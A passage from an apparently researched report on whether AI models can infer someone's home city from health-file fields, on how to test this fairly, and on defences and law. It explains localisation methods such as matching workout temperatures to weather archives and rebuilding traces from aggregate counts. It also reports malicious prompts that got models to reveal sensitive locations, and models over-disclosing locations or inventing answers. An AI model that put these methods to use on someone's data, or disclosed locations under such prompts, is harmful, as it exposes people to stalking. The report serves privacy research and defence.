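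The main obstacle may be access to the weather archive. Some assistants run code without an internet connection, and an ordinary web search returns pages rather than tables of hourly temperatures. A user can get around this by downloading the data and uploading it with the health file.

### Where the older findings don't carry over

Several striking results from earlier research relied on information that a model reading a health file usually lacks.

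| Earlier result | What the researchers had | What the model has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four points singled out 95% of phone users | 1.5 million traces on one shared map | One file with no places |
| Software recognised people by their activity | Earlier labelled recordings of the same people | Usually no earlier recording |
| Turns and climbs revealed a driver's route | Frequent readings and the right city's map | Daily totals and no known city |
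| Elevation profiles revealed the city for about 70% of routes | Altitudes along each route and a list of ten places | Total climb and a whole world of cities |
| Air pressure located migrating birds | Months of readings and a weather archive | Rarely any pressure readings, and an archive only through tools |

Unicity, the subject of the first row, doesn't carry over at all, because being unique doesn't tie a record to a city.

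The second result applies here only if the attacker has an older recording labelled with a city. Even then, matching by daily totals works for very few people.

The other three results don't carry over mainly because daily summaries leave out the data they rely on. A full export can include some of that data. If the file contained the altitude at every minute of a run, the elevation attack would be possible, although the model would have to choose among far more than ten cities. A model that can't name the city from Claude's Apple Health data could therefore succeed with an export from the same phone.

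### Where a model could do better

Earlier software usually handled one kind of signal, while a model can read everything in a file together, which can help it catch errors in a single signal. *GLOSS* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents that analyzes phone and watch data. When asked whether a test user was likely to go out, a simpler system concluded that the person hadn't moved for two days. GLOSS found 3,844 steps on the phone, ten floors climbed and connections to several Wi-Fi networks, and worked out that the watch's step count was wrong.

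An attacker could combine clues about a place in the same way. If a file contains five independent clues, each only three times as likely in Atlanta as elsewhere, together they are 243 times as likely there, which raises the probability that the user is in Atlanta from 0.2% to about 33%. This calculation doesn't apply to steps, distance and calories, because they are not independent of one another.

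Some clues may be text rather than numbers. A workout title can name a park, and the list of apps that supplied the data can include a local gym's. Older software built to analyze step counts or air pressure would ignore such text, but a language model reads it easily.

Models can also look for reference data during the attack, as the agents in the Swiss experiment did. An agent that finds dated workout temperatures in a file could look for a weather archive on its own. No published test appears to show an agent doing this with a health file.

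### How to test it fairly

A fair test needs real files from people whose home cities the researchers have confirmed. The volunteers should come from many cities, roughly in proportion to population, so that a model can estimate the base rates from city sizes. The researchers should test several versions of each file, from daily totals alone to the full set with time zone, altitude and temperature, to see which data reveal the city.

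The number of volunteers matters because step counts are expected to have such a small effect. If 2% of the volunteers live in the largest city, always guessing that city would be right 2% of the time. With 500 volunteers, a model that is no better than this could easily score anywhere from about 1% to 3% by chance, so a model would need to score about 4% to show a clear improvement.

#### Asking and scoring

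A test should ask the model to name the city without giving it a list to choose from. *InferPriv* (2026), which tests what models can infer about the writer of a message, does this. The model gives up to three guesses, most likely first, and leaves unused places blank instead of filling them with arbitrary guesses. A city test could use the same format and also ask for a probability for each guess.

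The researchers can then compare the model's probability for the true city with the base rate:

score in bits = log₂(model's probability ÷ base rate)

A model that gave Atlanta a probability of 89% for user B would score 8.8 bits. A model that gave it only 0.05% would score −2 bits, which is worse than if it had ignored the file and used Atlanta's base rate. The researchers can divide any leftover probability among the cities the model didn't name, in proportion to their base rates. A model that learns nothing from the files can't average above zero, except by luck.

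This score also penalizes false confidence. To check calibration separately, the researchers can group the guesses by stated probability. About 70% of the guesses given a 70% chance should be right.

Unlike the other measures, distance error shows how far off a guess is. Naming Greenville for a resident of Atlanta is a much smaller mistake than naming Tokyo. Reporting the median error and the share of guesses within 25 km would make the results easy to compare with those of the photo tests.

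As another control, the researchers can ask the same question with no file, or with a file from someone in another city. If the answers stay the same, the model is guessing without using the file.

#### Tools, repeats and refusals

Researchers should test each model on the same files without tools, with code, and with code plus weather and elevation data. They could allow open web search in a final test, but only after removing names, usernames and anything else that would let the model look up the volunteer instead of working out the city.

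The researchers should also run each question several times. Kodathala and colleagues asked six open-weight models the same 20 questions five times. When the prompt contained all the data, the models gave the same answer all five times on only 49% of the questions.

A model that doesn't name a city may be unable to, or it may be refusing for privacy reasons. If researchers count refusals as failures, the data will look safer than they are. In the photo test, for example, GPT-4o could locate many of the photos it left unanswered. The results should therefore separate wrong answers, statements that the evidence is too weak, and refusals.

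For user A, the right answer is that the evidence is too weak, and the strongest models seem able to give it. Kodathala and colleagues included five questions that the data couldn't answer, and all three frontier models answered "unknown" to every one. Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer to all five when the data was in its prompt.

#### Location hidden in the prompt

Assistants often receive a user's approximate location with each question, as the o3 model did when it guessed the location of a photo taken near its user's home. A test of whether a model can infer a city from health and motion data has to exclude this information, along with memories of earlier conversations, file names and device names.

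Models can mention a user's location even when the question is unrelated to it. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) asked five models 100 questions that had nothing to do with places, repeating them with each of 193 countries named in the prompt. The models almost never mentioned the country when the prompt didn't name it. When a short user profile named the country, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 16% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 32% when the country appeared in both the profile and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question.

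Replacing the country with "Unknown" didn't fully solve the problem. Llama's rate rose from 0.04% to 2.9%. Some of these answers treated "Unknown" as a place name, though, so they don't show that the model had guessed a real country. The safest choice is to leave the profile out.

The researchers could also put a false location in the prompt for some runs. If a profile that names Norway shifts a model's guesses for Atlanta residents towards Oslo, the model is relying on the prompt as well as the health data. This check would detect only obvious effects, because a model might use a location without naming it. Col and Chan likewise counted only explicit mentions.

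#### Files the model may have seen before

Public sensor datasets create a different problem. Researchers often collect them from volunteers in one town or at one university and name the place in the accompanying paper. If a model was trained on both the data and the paper, it might recognise the column names or even the readings and give the right city from memory. It isn't clear how much of this data current models have memorised, but the risk affects any test that reuses public files. For example, *HEARTS* draws on 16 existing datasets, and the GPT-4 experiment used data about a flat from a collection that has been online for years.

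A simple check is to show the model the first rows of a file and ask it to continue. If it reproduces later readings exactly, it has probably memorised them. A model could still recognise a dataset that it can't reproduce, so testing on recordings made after the model's training ended is a better safeguard.

Using simulated people, like the ten in *AskWearables*, would also avoid memorisation, but it would test only part of the question. A researcher can give a simulated Atlanta resident the right time zone, altitude and weather because these are known. The researcher also needs to find out whether people in Atlanta walk or sleep differently from people elsewhere, and that requires real volunteers.

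## What would reduce the risk?

Deleting altitude data from a health file makes the owner's city harder to find but leaves their step counts as distinctive as before. Rounding coordinates can hide a street address but usually not the city. The table rates how well six protections work against the three tasks an attacker might attempt.

| Protection | Singling out a record | Linking it to a name | Finding the city |
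| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarser places and times | Helps little | Helps, by hiding the building | No help, unless areas are larger than a city |
| Separate place codes for each person | Helps little | Helps, by hiding addresses | Works |
| Deleting altitude, temperature and time zone | No help | Helps little | Works for most files |
| Adding noise to published counts | Works, at a cost in accuracy | Works, at a cost in accuracy | No help |
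| Refusals by a model | No help | Helps against users of that model | Helps against users of that model |
| Altering photos before posting | Not relevant | Helps, by hiding the street | Helps in part |

### Coarsening, recoding and deleting

Making places and times coarser barely lowers unicity, which fell as about the 1/10 power of resolution in call records. It helps more against attacks that need to identify a specific building, such as Krumm's phone-book lookups and the Swiss agents. To hide someone's city, a publisher would have to release areas that each contain several cities, which would be too coarse for studying travel within any one of them.

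Making sensor readings coarser has limits too. Paul, Bovero and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Privacy as a Spectrum*, reduced motion signals to yes-or-no events and trained software to identify which of seven activities a person was doing. The software was right 30–35% of the time when the events came in shuffled pieces and 55–60% when the pieces were in their original order, compared with 14% for random guessing.

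The order of days also matters for finding a city. Without dates, an attacker comparing workout temperatures with weather records would have to try 365 possible start dates for each city, and would need about 8.5 more bits of evidence. Three months of temperatures may provide that much. The researchers who located the Japanese dataset recovered its hidden dates from holidays.

Separate location codes for each person hide the city, but the pattern of moves still singles out most people. A publisher can go further and release only the type of place. In *From Coordinates to Context*, Phan and Le (2026) converted students' coordinates into 103 types of location, such as dormitories, and then into broad categories such as home, school, work and recreation. An attacker then identified the right student on the first guess 15% of the time. In a separate dataset, the detailed types alone allowed an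 attacker to re-identify over 96% of people.

Software that recognises stress did about as well with the broad categories as with a less private version of the data. The test used only 1,131 daily stress reports from a group of 48 students, so it could easily have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

Removing place-dependent fields works best against localisation, but only if the publisher removes enough of them. In the earlier example of user B, the time zone, altitude and workout temperatures together gave an 89% probability of Atlanta. Using the same assumed shares, the probability would change as follows:

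| Fields removed | Probability of Atlanta |
| --- | --- |
| None | 89% |
| Altitude | 46% |
| Workout temperatures | 14% |
| Altitude and temperatures | 1.7% |
| Altitude, temperatures and time zone | 0.2% |

The drawback is that some health questions need these fields. Suppose a runner's heart rate is ten beats a minute higher in July than in April, on the same route at the same pace. If the file shows 32°C in July and 14°C in April, an assistant can attribute the increase to the heat. Without the temperatures, it might suggest that she is losing fitness or falling ill.

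The phone could instead label each workout "hot", "mild" or "cold" before sharing it. That would be enough to answer the runner's question, and many cities have hot Julys. Similarly, "below 1,500 metres" would reveal very little about where most people live, although "above 1,500 metres" would still help locate someone in Mexico City.

### Publishing counts instead of traces

Some phone companies publish only how many people were near each antenna in each time slot. These counts can still reveal individual movements, even though no line of the data describes one person. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt individual traces from such counts without any other information about the people. They recovered 73% of the points in the traces of 100,000 phone customers and 91% for 15,500 users of an app, all in one large Chinese city.

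The attack turns each count back into a set of nameless positions, so a count of three becomes three people at that antenna. It then links the positions over time:

- **At night**, people mostly stay where they are, so the software links each position to the nearest one in the next half hour.
- **During the day**, it assumes that people keep moving in the same direction at the same speed, and chooses the links that minimise the total distance between predicted and actual positions.
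- **Between days**, it joins the daily traces that visit the most similar places.

For the last step, the software calculates how much more varied two days are together than separately:

gain = entropy of both days combined − average entropy of the two days

Suppose two daily traces are each split equally between two antennas, so each has an entropy of one bit. If both contain the same two antennas, the combined entropy is also one bit and the gain is zero, so the traces probably belong to the same person. If they share no antennas, the combined entropy is two bits and the gain is one bit.

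The two most-visited places were enough to single out over 95% of the rebuilt traces, so an attacker who knew someone's home and workplace could often find where else they went that week.

The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated. Xu and colleagues scored each rebuilt trace against the most similar real one, after filling gaps in the real data by assuming steady movement. Their separate test of dataset size also found only about 50% accuracy for 100,000 people, which is hard to reconcile with 73%.

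Making the data coarser had mixed effects. When the researchers merged antennas into districts of about 100, the share of points they recovered rose from 73% to 89%, because movements between large areas are easier to predict, but the share of traces that could be singled out from two places fell from 95% to 62%. Lengthening the time slots from half an hour to three hours helped the attacker on both measures.

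Differential privacy offers stronger protection. A method of publishing data is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's records changes the probability of every possible result by no more than a fixed factor. Publishers usually achieve this by adding enough random noise to each count to mask the largest change one person's records could make.

In aggregate mobility data, this protects each person's contribution to the counts. An attacker can still learn that a station is busy at 8:00, but not much about whether a particular person was there. The protection doesn't hide the city, since the counts are useful only if people know which places they describe.

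The noise can make the counts much less accurate. Someone who appears in every half-hour slot for a week contributes to 336 counts. If the fixed factor is about 2.7, a common choice, the simplest method adds noise averaging 336 to every count. In the Chinese data, each antenna served only about 12 of the 100,000 customers at any moment, so the noise would be far larger than the counts. With districts of about 1,250 people and four time slots a day, the noise would average 28, or about 2% of each count. Coarsening is therefore much more useful combined with noise than alone.

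Thees and colleagues argue that data publishers should adopt methods with formal guarantees of this kind instead of assuming that re-identification is too much work. Such methods suit statistics about crowds but are little use for the watch user's own file, because noise large enough to hide one person's contribution would also destroy the information that person wants to ask about.

### Controls on the phone

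In 2018, Mosenia and colleagues reported that any installed app could read a phone's accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer and barometer without the user's approval. Google and Apple have since tightened some of the rules. The table shows the rules as of 2025, and no later change is apparent.

| Data | Android | iPhone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw acceleration and rotation | No prompt | No prompt for apps, but websites must ask |
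| Air pressure | No prompt | Prompt |
| Step counts | Prompt | Prompt |

An Android app needs permission to count steps, which reveal almost nothing about the city, but it can read air pressure without permission, and air pressure can help reveal a route. Android also stops apps in the background from reading motion sensors continuously, but an app can get around this by displaying a notification while it runs.

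Android limits most apps to 200 readings per second. This does not stop PinMe, which needs only one reading every ten seconds to follow a car. A limit strict enough to stop it would also disrupt fitness trackers and fall detectors, which need more frequent readings. Mosenia and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit to the activity, so that an app gets frequent readings while someone runs and few while they drive.

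Researchers also considered adding noise to the sensor readings. Moderate noise did little to stop PinMe because it relies on large features, such as turns and the duration of a flight, while heavy noise would interfere with legitimate apps. A switch that turns off all sensors would work better, and Android has one in its developer settings, but it only protects people who know about it and remember to use it.

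Hiding the phone's internet address is a simpler defence against localisation, because PinMe usually gets the city from it.

#### Consent screens that describe the consequences

Phones do ask for permission before giving apps access to photos, contacts and GPS. Radway and colleagues explain that Apple requires apps to state why they want such data and Google doesn't. Neither company can check what an app's developer does with the data afterwards.

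Based on their experiment with PRIVA-SEE, researchers recommend that permission screens describe the privacy consequences as well as the benefits. A request for location would warn that the app can probably infer where the user lives and works. The researchers also want phones to flag sensitive new data, such as a photo of a medical bill, and to log which individual photos an app opens. Apple's current report shows only that an app used the photo library.

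Some evidence suggests that such warnings would change people's minds. After seeing what the models had inferred about them, 52% of participants said they would handle permissions differently, and 28% said they wouldn't. Participants' willingness to share fell most for photos. The researchers didn't check whether people later changed their behavior.

A warning for health data could be equally specific, such as "Your time zone, altitude and workout temperatures may reveal your city." This would help more than a general request to share workouts, because few people would guess that a temperature can reveal a location.

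### Refusals and coarse answers

An AI company can also train its model not to reveal locations. Refusing every request would be crude, since someone who has forgotten where they took a holiday photo has a good reason to ask. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge when to reveal a location. Naming a famous landmark is usually harmless, but naming the street corner in a photo of a protest could endanger the people in it.

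GPT-5 gave too much location detail 47.6% of the time. The best model, o3, chose the same level of detail as human judges in 49.7% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave exact locations in 95.6% of the sensitive cases when the researchers tried to manipulate the models with malicious prompts. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A model can also give a coarser answer, such as the country or the city without the street. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) compares ways to produce such answers in four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including adding a written privacy policy to the prompt, training the model further, and shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with revealing less.

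This judgement is harder with health files than with photos. A photo of a protest shows that people may be at risk, but a table of sleep times looks the same whether the user is its owner or a violent former partner. Owners also have a legitimate reason to ask what their data reveal. A model could help them protect themselves without naming the city by answering "probably on US Eastern Time" and listing the fields that reveal more about location.

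The main objection is that an attacker can use a different tool. Thees and colleagues expect that open-weight models of moderate size could carry out much of their attack on ordinary hardware, leaving no record with any AI company. Someone who runs such a model can also remove its privacy prompt or retrain it. A short program can compare workout temperatures with a weather archive without any AI model.

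Chatbot refusals still have some value because many attackers without technical skill would probably give up. Refusals therefore protect better against an angry acquaintance than against a data broker.

### Altering photos before sharing them

People who post photos can try to mislead models instead of relying on them to refuse to guess the location. *GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes small changes to a photo's pixels that people barely notice but that disrupt a model's guess. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a related method that pushes a photo towards the visual features of a chosen false location. Its tests of how well this works include a subset of the DoxBench photos from California.

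| Model | False location | Placed within 25 km | Placed within 200 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | None (original photos) | 57% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | China | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | India | 23% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None (original photos) | 50% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | China | 8% | 75% |

The method hides the city much better than the region. Claude placed more of the altered photos than the originals within 200 km of their true location, because it gave an answer for 83% of the altered photos and 70% of the originals.

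Other defences change the objects in a photo. *GeoCloak* (2026) targets small clues such as street signs, which are often the most useful to a model and the least important to human viewers. Shi and colleagues developed a similar defence, GeoShift, which picks a false location with similar scenery and changes the clues to match. For example, it might give a photo of one temperate suburb the street fixtures of another.

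GeoShift cut the share of photos that Gemini-3-Flash placed within 1 km of their true location from 26% to 4%, and GPT-5-mini's share from 17% to 2%. The median error rose to over 1,000 km. An attacker who asked for several candidate locations, or told the model to ignore conflicting clues, regained some accuracy.

These defences can't protect photos that are already online, and a future model may be able to infer the location despite them. Rewriting a street sign also makes the photo a false record, which matters if it is later used as evidence or in news reporting.

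### Personal data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, organisations must consider all the means "reasonably likely" to be used, including their cost, the time they take and the available technology. Cheaper attacks can therefore turn data that once counted as anonymous into personal data. Thees and colleagues argue that AI agents strengthen the case for treating location traces as personal data because they make such attacks quick and cheap.

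The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute. The hospital can still identify the patients, but the data may be anonymous for the institute. If the institute were only processing the records on the hospital's behalf, they would be personal data for both.

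The likely audience matters too. The EU's highest court once considered a press release meant for journalists, so the EDPB concludes that the test had to include the skills of investigative reporters. By the same reasoning, anyone who publishes health files on the open web should probably consider readers with AI agents.

Singling out is one criterion, but a unique record isn't automatically personal data. The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* stresses that the record must also allow an organisation to distinguish the person and treat them differently. Three months of daily step counts may be unique and still be anonymous to someone who can't link them to a person. Such a file would fail the test for isolated records in the EDPB's draft, but a failure only means that further analysis is needed.

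#### Is an inferred city personal data?

Suppose an assistant concludes that a user lives in Atlanta. That inference is very probably personal data for the company that runs the assistant, because it describes her and the company can identify her through her account. A wrong guess probably counts too, since the GDPR gives people the right to correct inaccurate personal data.

If a researcher infers a person's city from a file with no names, whether the file is personal data depends on what else the researcher can find out. Hundreds of thousands of people live in Atlanta, so the city alone wouldn't identify someone. But if the file also gives the person's age and running club, knowing the city could make them easy to find. The inference would then help turn the whole file into personal data.

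The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it may offer little help against a private individual who asks a chatbot about someone else. Stalking laws are more likely to apply.

According to the IAPP, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EU's member states agreed their position on the wider package of changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), reports that they kept the existing definition. The final text still depends on negotiations with the European Parliament.

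### Location brokers in the United States

American regulators have concentrated on companies that sell actual locations. The Federal Trade Commission (2025) accused the data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel of selling sensitive location data without verifying that people had consented. Gravy drew virtual boundaries around places such as clinics and churches and sold lists of people who had visited them. Its data covered roughly a billion devices, according to Radway and colleagues.

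The FTC's final order bans the companies from selling, disclosing or using sensitive location data, with some exceptions. They must also check that their suppliers obtained consent for precise locations, according to the National Law Review. Days before the order became final, news emerged that hackers had breached Gravy, and the order couldn't protect people whose data the hackers already had.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the communications regulator in its effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, according to Techdirt. Both cases concern locations that companies collected. These rules probably don't cover a city that a model infers from temperatures and sleep times, because it is neither a precise location nor something a phone company recorded.
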